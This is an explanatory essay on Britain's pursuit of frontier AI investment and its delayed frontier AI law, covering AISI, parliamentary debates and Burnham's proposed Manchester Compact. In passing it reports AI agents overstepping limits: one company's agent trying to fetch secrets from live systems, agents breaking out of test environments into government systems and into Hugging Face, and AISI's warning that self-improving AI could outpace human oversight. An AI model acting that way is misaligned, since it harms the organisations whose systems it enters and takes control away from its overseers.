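# Britain's ambition to build frontier AI and its lack of frontier AI rules

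## Britain's two promises on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them. Most of those companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, though some have offices and laboratories in Britain. Britain is a middle power in AI, meaning that it has real influence and resources but is much smaller in the field than the two leaders. Since Labour won the general election of July 2024, British governments have promised to attract frontier developers and to place legal duties on them. By early December 2026 they had put money and staff into attracting developers but had not published a bill to impose the duties.

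Both promises appear in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), a short written statement that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, made to the UK Parliament on 26 July 2024. Kyle said he had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to draw up a plan for the growth of the AI sector, with recommendations due by September. He also gave the next steps on regulating frontier systems.

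The promise to regulate came from Labour's election manifesto, which had pledged binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, repeated the pledge. Kyle described it as an intention to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". He did not specify the requirements, but said they would apply to a small number of developers, create no new rules for people who use AI, and deal with "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". The law would also make the existence and remit of the government's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, depend on an act of Parliament instead of a minister's decision. A consultation would open "shortly".

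Kyle argued that the frontier bill would help industry by ending developers' uncertainty about future rules and strengthening public trust and business confidence. In July 2024, the minister responsible for both promises either saw no conflict between them or did not acknowledge one.

### The "maker" goal

The UK government published Clifford's 50 recommendations as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. His three goals were for Britain to invest in the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skills and regulation), push the public and private sectors to adopt the technology, and become "an AI maker, not an AI taker". To meet the third goal, he said the government should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI".

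A taker, in this sense, is a country that buys advanced AI from abroad and has to accept the choices that foreign companies and governments have built into it. A maker is a country that has companies at the frontier, earns money from them and has a say in what they do. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, described the same divide in terms of trade in his foreword to the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on the same day. He wrote that some countries will export AI breakthroughs and the others will have to import them.

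A British rival to OpenAI would be only one way to meet the "maker" goal. Clifford wanted "national champions" at critical layers of the "AI stack", the chain that runs from chips and data centres through models to the products built on them. He listed DeepMind among the "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014, and counted the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the country's strengths. His last recommendation proposed a new state unit, UK Sovereign AI, which could start companies, invest in them, or partner with firms already at the frontier. Much of the "maker" goal therefore depends on foreign-owned companies that can choose where to put their next laboratory.

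Clifford wanted these companies in Britain for more than jobs and tax. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times the computing power used for those of 2019, and if progress continued at that rate, he expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. The people and countries that decide how such systems operate, including how safe they are, would then have great influence over everyone else. He argued that Britain could join in those decisions if it had a stake in the companies and was their "natural home"; otherwise others would make them "entirely outside our borders". He thought the market would not fund a new challenger, given the existing firms' lead, so the state had to act. UK Sovereign AI would offer investment, sites for data centres, access to valuable public data, help in bringing staff from overseas and contact with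 the security services. In exchange, it was to secure for Britain a share of the profits and influence over the governance of frontier AI.

Clifford called this an "asymmetric bet" because the country would still benefit from the infrastructure and talent if AI progress slowed, but would lose far more by staying out if the technology kept advancing. That is a reasonable argument for spending money, but it leaves a gap on governance because Clifford never explained how a host country would exercise its influence. It might do so through a shareholding, a condition in a contract, or a minister's ability to phone a chief executive who works nearby. Unlike a statute, each of these depends on the company's agreement. His only example of influence already won was the AI Safety Institute, whose standing came from testing models.

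Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation a strength relative to more regulated jurisdictions and urged the government to preserve it. One of his core principles was that ministers should ask whether each element of the plan benefits people and organisations "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK". A law that put duties on frontier developers would have had to pass that test too. But he also wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and in recommendation 23 he called it essential to "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". He added that any such regulation should above all preserve the capability, trust and collaboration that the institute had built up.

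The government agreed to recommendation 23, but the main text of its response included only a promise to set out its approach to AI regulation. The specific commitment appears in a table further down, where the government promised to consult on legislation that would give "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect citizens from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. It also repeated its intention to make the institute a statutory body. The table gives spring 2025 as the date for the whole entry, which also covers the institute's funding. In July 2024 Kyle had expected the consultation "shortly", but six months later it had still not begun, and the government now listed growth before protection among its reasons for legislation.

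### What the AI Security Institute is

The government founded the institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses and researches how to make AI safer. According to Clifford's plan for the UK government, it was the first body of its kind to evaluate frontier models before their release. It relies on developers agreeing to these tests, since no law requires them to.

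AISI has technical skill but no legal authority. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called AISI's work "invaluable" but wrote that it "is not a regulator". According to the committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. It also does not require anyone to act if AISI's staff judge a model to be dangerous and its developer judges it safe.

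### What existing law covers

Britain has no general AI statute. Regulators apply the law of their own fields to the software companies use. The Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, enforces data protection law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes under the Online Safety Act and recently updated its codes on detecting intimate image abuse, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Since 2018 the Network and Information Systems Regulations have required operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives electricity supply, clean water and the National Health Service as examples of what the rules protect.

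Clifford wanted these regulators to have more money and AI expertise, and to publish each year how they had helped innovation. The new statutory powers he imagined would loosen restrictions. If regulators proved too cautious, a central body might issue trial licences overriding a sector's rules and take on the liability itself.

This arrangement deals mainly with uses of AI. A hospital that buys a model to read scans must protect its patients' data and answer for their treatment. The model's developer also has general duties, such as those covering any personal data it processes, but these are the same whether the model is a simple classifier or can break into computer networks unaided. British law imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities, which were the subject of the promised frontier bill.

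Three gaps in British law matter most. A frontier developer does not have to submit a new model for testing before release or show a public authority evidence that the model is safe. It does not have to report that a model has escaped from a test environment, or nearly did, unless another law, such as the rules on personal data breaches, requires it. And no minister or regulator has a power designed for frontier AI to make a developer delay or withdraw a dangerous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed all three among ten gaps in the British framework. It also found too little control over what companies do with a model internally before release, and weak safeguards for open-weight models, which nobody can reliably recall once the public has downloaded them.

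Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their own systems meet them. It asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. The only institutional change Kyle announced in 2024 was to give AISI a basis in statute, whereas the committee wants a separate body to handle enforcement, with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

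### The position in early December 2026

The closest thing to a frontier AI law before Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update the 2018 network and information systems regulations. It passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached its committee stage in the Lords in September, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules and require organisations in its scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This duty would apply to operators of services, so building a frontier model would not by itself bring a company under it.

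In the autumn ministers began to use this bill for AI. In September *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 12 October the government said it would look at strengthening the bill and the wider law, and at ways to identify and report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

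Commentators disagreed about how far-reaching the change was. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that a new government clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refused. Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard read the bill's AI clause much more narrowly. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, he explained that it lets the government gather information after an incident that results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name one incident that the clause would cover, and he replied that he might need to answer by letter. HelmGuard had caught one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from live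 systems. Its defences stopped the agent, so no incident occurred, and the bill would not require a company to report such a near miss.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause falls short of the 2024 promise. Kyle had promised standing requirements for everyone who builds the most powerful models. Under the clause, a developer would be covered as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre uses its model, and ministers could choose whether to act. A separate difficulty is how far any British statute could bind companies in California or China.

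Andy Burnham, who had by then succeeded Starmer as prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that frontier AI posed "huge risks" and was advancing faster than anyone had expected. He had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He wanted the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a voluntary "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. These measures are close to the duties that the MPs had found missing from British law twelve days earlier. At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered AISI's help with evaluations. He "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, according to 10 Downing Street's release the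 next day, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The only bill named in that release was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government still had to pass.

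## The case that courting developers prevents regulating them

Critics of the government argue that its pursuit of AI companies explains why Britain has no law to govern them. Few of them spell out the whole argument, but it has four steps:

1. Britain wants frontier developers to invest, hire and build there.
2. Developers can take their money and staff to another country if they dislike British rules.
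3. Ministers therefore avoid placing binding duties on them.
4. Without binding duties, each company decides for itself whether its models are safe.

The argument can hold even if developers would stay, because ministers who wrongly expect them to leave would still hold back from legislating.

Frank Hansen's article *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, published in the magazine Chartist in autumn 2026, comes nearest to making the whole case. He asked whether the government, in its "dash for growth", had risked letting big American technology companies "capture" British policy. In the study of regulation, capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Hansen pointed to the money those companies spend on influencing governments and to the Tech Prosperity Deal that Starmer signed with Donald Trump. In his account, Labour then abandoned its manifesto pledge in favour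 of a much weaker Regulating for Growth Bill. The order of events fits his argument, but the government could also have changed its mind about a frontier law for some other reason.

### Who holds each part of the argument

Ministers openly say they want AI investment. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong, answering for the government, described growth zones for data centres, a Sovereign AI Unit with about £500 million for British start-ups, and agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. "The UK should not be an AI taker", he said (Hansard, 2026). MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government's approach had been "to focus on the growth benefits", though they credited it with reducing some risks, especially to national security. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment*,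 a piece for Oxford University, that the public should demand more than promises of growth while AI companies warn of existential risks.

Critics are less willing to say developers would leave. In the January debate the Conservative peer Baroness Harding wanted rules, but said she understood why people resist legislation for fear that "technologists and technology will simply go elsewhere". Her model was Mary Warnock's inquiry of 1982 to 1984 into human fertilisation and embryology, which produced the rule that researchers may not keep human embryos beyond 14 days. That rule has lasted 40 years, although the technology was global and many people feared it.

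The Lords debated the subject again on 4 June. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told her own government that "the UK fears impeding growth", according to Hansard (2026). Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, believed that strict rules would put Britain at a competitive disadvantage and so opposed them. Lord Black, another Conservative, called the technology companies' warnings about economic damage "nonsense". The day before, Google had announced that it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide, after Britain's competition authority set binding requirements for its search service. Black took this as proof that "big tech will not flee".

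Google's decision is weak evidence about where a developer would put its next laboratory. The competition authority's requirements bind a company because it supplies customers in Britain, wherever it keeps its staff. A rule that bound only companies operating in the country would give them a reason to move, so ministers could have more to fear from a frontier law of that kind than from one that covered any company supplying British customers.

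The critics' best evidence is the lack of duties on frontier developers. In June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the frontier bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation", according to Hansard. In January he had asked Leong whether regulating AI only where people use it was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from infrastructure and data to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

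On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". In response, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. She said even a duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked. In the remarks ITPro quoted, Polo did not blame the pursuit of investment for the lack of duties on developers.

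Ministers give other reasons for waiting. Baroness Lloyd told peers in June that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Breese (2026) reported in the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan thought copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in the article thought Narayan was overstating the law. Breese also described legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with the harm that AI already does, which could slow a bill even if no minister cared about investment.

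Several peers objected to leaving safety to the companies. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said in January that hoping companies "have the best of intentions is not an appropriate strategy", according to Hansard. Baroness Cass, who sits without a party, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought it would be a failure if only the companies made these decisions. In June the Labour peer Lord Watson said a "more blindly profit-driven company" might not act as Anthropic had when it kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because of the model's dangerous capabilities.

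Young used the same model to argue the opposite. He took Anthropic's referral of Mythos to AISI for a safety evaluation as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Three months later Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, a legal commentary, reported that Anthropic had not submitted a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, a first for a major model. In October ITPro reported that AISI had again received major American models before release. The developers made both decisions themselves, which supports the critics' point but does not prove that Anthropic judged its own model badly.

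Companies also make safety decisions long before release. In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, AISI warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", though it said how far this would go was highly uncertain. Burnham read the letter to MPs in an exchange published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Staff who object to such work might find it hard to speak up. Former employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that commercial pressure, contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage people from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

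### Promoter, investor and rule-maker

A related objection is that one government cannot invest in AI companies, partner with them and regulate them well at the same time. In his January speech Leong said the Sovereign AI Unit would give Britain "a stake at every layer of the AI stack". He also described the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as a way to secure access to their models and influence their development, and said ministers were working out what regulation was needed. In June a single reply from Lloyd covered the sovereign AI fund, the growth zones, AISI's tests and the government's approach to regulation.

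A government has different incentives in each of these jobs. As a promoter, it succeeds when companies open laboratories and pledge money, so it has a reason to avoid any rule that makes the country less attractive. As an investor, it gains when the companies it has backed grow, and loses when rules raise their costs. As a rule-maker, it must be prepared to delay a product or stop a training run, whatever this costs the company. A minister responsible for all three sees the drawbacks of strictness straight away, in a cancelled project or a smaller return, but it is hard to take credit for preventing an accident.

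A government that depends on American companies for frontier models also has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them, even if it owns no shares in them. Baroness Kidron, another peer without a party, argued in January that a state has no sovereignty over systems it "cannot inspect, audit or exit". Her example was a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract with Palantir, an American data company. She wanted Britain to keep "the ultimate power to say no". Leong accepted that American companies are the main source of frontier models, and said the aim should be resilience and strategic advantage rather than total self-reliance.

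The worry about shareholdings is weaker, at least for now. The £500 million is for British start-ups, and the frontier bill was meant to cover only a few developers. Owning part of a small British company gives ministers little reason to spare OpenAI from regulation, and might encourage them to restrain it. This would change if the Sovereign AI Unit took stakes in frontier developers, as Clifford's plan allowed. Kidron told Leong she had heard "again and again" from British companies that American ones dominated discussions about the fund, and Leong promised to reply in writing.

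In 2024, before Labour took office, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", according to SCL. It wanted safeguards inside the technology department against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported. Even without bribery or bad faith, officials who learn most of what they know about a technology from a few companies may come to see it as those companies do. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he faced MPs in November and asked, among other things, what governments should be doing, according to 10 Downing Street. He had good reason to ask them, since they know the technology well, but they also run companies that a frontier law would bind.

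A government captured by industry might just as easily pass a law as avoid one. The Lords committee feared that a few firms would come to control the market, and it thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of safety. Young said similarly in June that red tape favours companies that can afford compliance departments. According to Mondaq, the head of the American Federal Trade Commission has called lobbying for such rules "moat digging". OpenAI has suggested that Britain needs rules specific to AI, with AISI in a central role. This makes it harder to argue that ministers must avoid all rules to keep developers happy, though a company can support regulation in general and still oppose the duties that would cost it most.

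Those who take the objection seriously want different bodies to do the jobs. Lord Tarassenko, who also sits without a party, told peers that AISI was only a unit within the technology department and that a future government could close it overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that allots time to such bills. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further in July 2026, calling for a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Commons committee also called for such a regulator four months later.

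In his October speech, Narayan gave a historical reason for building expertise. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. AISI, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts but no frontier law to enforce.

### The argument that safeguards support growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also demanded a law, but for a different reason. In November 2026 its MPs argued that Britain will gain most from AI if people and businesses across the economy use it, which they will not do unless they trust it. They said recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, had damaged that trust, and the government could restore it only by managing the risks. They concluded that safeguards would help growth and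 that delaying them would hold it back.

The committee's MPs calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They based this on an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity over the next decade. They also thought Britain could export its skill in testing AI. According to SCL, they expected effective protections to give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt the technology.

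The £400 billion is an upper limit on what AI might add to the economy. It does not measure how much of that gain depends on a frontier law, and the MPs would need other evidence that small firms are holding back because nobody regulates Anthropic. Those firms may worry more about cost, poor results or their customers' data, and existing law already covers customer data. Clement-Jones told peers in June that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. But that support does not show that people are avoiding AI because there is no regulator.

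Others have argued that delay itself harms business. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, said in January that companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed while the government left them "in a state of flux". Kyle had made a similar case for the frontier bill in 2024. In June Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, argued that Britain's legal sector was investing heavily in AI and needed a single set of principles to keep its international lead. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, relied less on the economic argument when he opened its inquiry. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quoted him as saying that companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

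### Where the critics disagree

Hansen and the committee both want Labour to legislate, but they disagree about what the delay has achieved. If developers can leave and ministers are trying to keep them, postponing the bill protects investment that a stricter government might lose. Critics who accept this must argue that safety matters more than that investment. The committee sees no such trade-off, because it thinks Britain's larger gains come from using AI and depend on trust. If so, delaying the bill to help growth is a mistake even for a minister whose priority is growth.

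Most of the peers who want rules side with the committee. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who opened the June debate, called the choice between regulation and innovation a "falsehood", and Harding said that good regulation and growth "go hand in hand". The Ada Lovelace Institute is also closer to the committee than to Hansen. In *Great public expectations*, Imogen Parker wrote for the institute in late 2025 that making AI "safe before sale" would build public confidence and help people to deploy it. The institute had warned in an earlier report that the government's approach to regulation could undermine its ambition to make Britain an "AI superpower", according to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*. Even Hansen thought the manifesto's bill could help to drive growth, though he objected to growth that depends on pleasing American companies.

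Ministers deny the trade-off too. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that people too often see innovation and safety as competing aims, according to UK Parliament. Lloyd said in June that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off", but her example was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products in sandboxes, which are controlled trials supervised by a regulator. Clement-Jones feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to suspend the law permanently. So when ministers and their critics agree that rules help growth, they may have different rules in mind. Leong also agreed with the committee that trust "turns safety into growth", but he expected independent assurance services and AISI's voluntary work to supply much of that trust, while the MPs think only enforceable duties will be enough.

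The argument that courting developers prevents regulation depends on five conditions. Britain must have gained, or have good reason to expect, enough from frontier developers for their departure to hurt. The wish to attract them must have influenced the decision to postpone the bill. Developers must be willing to move or withhold investment because of a frontier law, or ministers must at least believe they are. Voluntary testing must leave unchecked some dangerous decisions that a legal duty would change. Finally, a British law must be able to bind developers based abroad; otherwise, ministers have given up little safety by failing to pass one.

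## The case for putting investment and testing before a frontier law

Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, defended the government's course before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 and the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. Burnham answered MPs' questions on AI on 30 November. Neither man ruled out a law, but both defended the government's approach of attracting investment, building expertise, testing models and seeking agreement abroad before deciding on new duties for developers.

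Their defence combines four independent arguments. First, safety and growth go together, so Britain need not choose. Second, existing regulators and AISI can act sooner than Parliament, and a statute would soon be out of date. Third, a country that hosts AI companies has more influence over them than one that only writes rules. Fourth, most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the rules for them have to be international.

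### Growth that depends on trust

Narayan described three national strategies in July, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The United States concentrates on inventing frontier models, and India on getting small models to millions of people. Britain, he said, invents in a few areas, such as drug discovery and computer vision, but puts most of its effort into getting people and firms to use AI. It is not spending large sums of public money on a frontier language model.

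Like the MPs who want a frontier law, Narayan thinks AI adoption depends on trust. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI "with trust" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He wanted to build that trust through AISI's expertise, quick action when something goes wrong, and rules that can change with the technology. One of his examples was the AI Growth Lab, which would run sandboxes for new products. The government had consulted on which rights no trial should be able to relax, and the first that came to Narayan's mind were human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

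Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the July hearing that firms' use of AI was often widespread "but quite shallow", partly because people were unsure how far to trust it. He also blamed a confusing market, in which a new model can overturn within months what a firm has learned. John Cooper, a Conservative MP, recalled hearing about a household-name company that had asked Newcastle University to "give us AI" and had no idea what it meant. A frontier law would not help that company, so ministers have some grounds for thinking practical help matters more to adoption now.

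A month earlier, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander had turned the argument round in the Lords. She said regulation "is not antithetical to growth" (Parallel Parliament, 2026) and contrasted the government's cyber security law, which covers several sectors, with its hesitation over AI safety. Her point is hard to answer on Narayan's own terms, so ministers need a further reason to think that testing and existing regulators will produce trust sooner than a law would.

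### Regulators and testers before a statute

Narayan thinks governments regulate better when they can name the harm. He told the February hearing that ministers look for harms that existing law misses and close each gap. They found one such gap in the Online Safety Act, which covered search engines, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other, but left out some chatbots. The government sought a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. It also moved to make clear that model developers face a distinct criminal liability over the creation of child sexual abuse material.

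Narayan accepted that most regulators check whether a company has obeyed the law only after a product's release. AISI also tests the largest models before release, and he called the combination "an appropriate starting position". He thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, which needs approval before sale. He described AISI's access to unreleased models as "unparalleled globally" and saw no sign that changing its legal status would improve that access, though he promised to keep the question under review.

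Some lawyers in private practice share his doubts about a statute. In *AI & Human Rights*, an article for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) pointed out that an AI Act would take time to draft and bring into force, that AI products are hard to regulate as finished goods because developers keep updating them after release, and that a single regulator might know too little about the many industries that use AI. These points count most against the wide-ranging act that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted. Labour's frontier bill was much narrower, so whoever enforced it would not have needed to understand hospitals and law firms. It could still have become outdated quickly if Parliament had fixed a definition of the most powerful models. The government's handling of chatbots suggests that Parliament could avoid this problem by granting a power and letting ministers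 settle the details later.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before anyone deployed it. He could think of one example, the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Chi Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at the whole field and could not answer for regulators outside his department.

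Closing gaps one harm at a time also delays action until after people have been harmed. Ministers acted on bereaved parents' accounts of what their children had experienced online, but nobody could give such accounts of the future systems that the frontier bill was meant to cover. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, UK Parliament published a letter asking the government whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

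In September Narayan set out the government's approach in an article for the Times. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, which enclosed the article, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the "overriding priority" and kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers then had to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose chair, Alex Sobel, had said that no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Their reply in November did not commit them to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, but they would keep the law under review.

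The claim that regulators can act sooner than Parliament grew weaker after 2024. More than two years passed after that year's King's Speech, which was long enough for Parliament to pass a short bill.

### Influence through hosting

Narayan told MPs in July that a country is sovereign if it can get the equipment it needs to function and can shape the technology "in the light of your values". He does not claim that Britain can build every layer of AI itself. He described three steps towards sovereignty, a "ladder of strategic leverage". A country first secures enough of what it cannot make, and he had negotiated for 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It then buys from several suppliers so that none can dictate terms, which is why he had approached Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, rivals of the dominant chipmaker Nvidia. Finally, it builds its own products where it is strong,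 such as chips for running models that others have trained. He called the growth zones for data centres "foundational" because British companies serving the health service or national security need computing power in the country.

The strongest version of the argument is that investment and testing give Britain bargaining power. A government that can only forbid things has little to offer a company that does no business in its country, but one that can offer sites, customers, researchers and skilled testers can ask for something in return. Narayan expected Britain to have much more leverage in five years than it had over the previous 15 to 20, and so more ability to shape the technology.

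AISI is the best evidence that Britain already has influence. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in April that other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the evaluation, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada to shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become the coordinator of an international network for measuring advanced AI, which has nine other members. But Britain earned this standing by being good at testing. AISI could test Anthropic's models even if Anthropic had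 no office in London, so its success is weak evidence of what a country gains from hosting developers.

Byrne raised the harder problem in July, when he reminded Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence. Narayan replied with his ladder, which is mainly a plan for securing supplies. More chip suppliers would help Britain bargain over price and delivery, but they would not stop Washington from holding back an American model, nor would they let a British minister delay a training run in California. To show that Britain can pass his second test, shaping the technology, Narayan needs an example of a developer that changed its conduct because it had invested in Britain.

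### An international agreement first

Burnham gave his statement to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, and read them the letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one without human involvement and the process repeats. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript that Byrne published. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

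The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the evidence in the letter. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher oversaw agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI's concern applies even without full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other models, and any mistakes those models miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may find out late what those models can do.

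The directors also gave reasons for doubt. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates.

Burnham responded with four principles. People must stay in control at every level, so that they can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and incidents. They must accept independent checks, perhaps by experts working inside the laboratories. They should build AI for public benefit and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

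Burnham hopes to turn these principles into the Manchester Compact at the G20 leaders' summit in the city, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI was to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, where Britain would take over the presidency. Inc. Russia described these as drafts of voluntary industry standards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which lets ministers add requirements, does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

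There is a good case for putting investment and testing before a law. A model built in California or China could harm people in Britain whatever British law required, and Britain might struggle to bind its developer by statute. Common international rules would save companies from meeting different demands in each country and leave them fewer countries with laxer rules. Britain has some standing to propose such rules, since AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham told MPs that some people in AI companies had said governments needed to intervene.

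The plan's greatest weakness is that it needs the United States and China. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Politico reported that a senior figure close to the British discussions expected to need something like a "coalition of the willing", the name of the group of countries supporting Ukraine. The Greek news site Enikos noted in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, its account of the Politico report, that this group had spent almost two years on a postwar security plan that was still not in place. Another person familiar with the talks thought success would be a huge win for middle powers.

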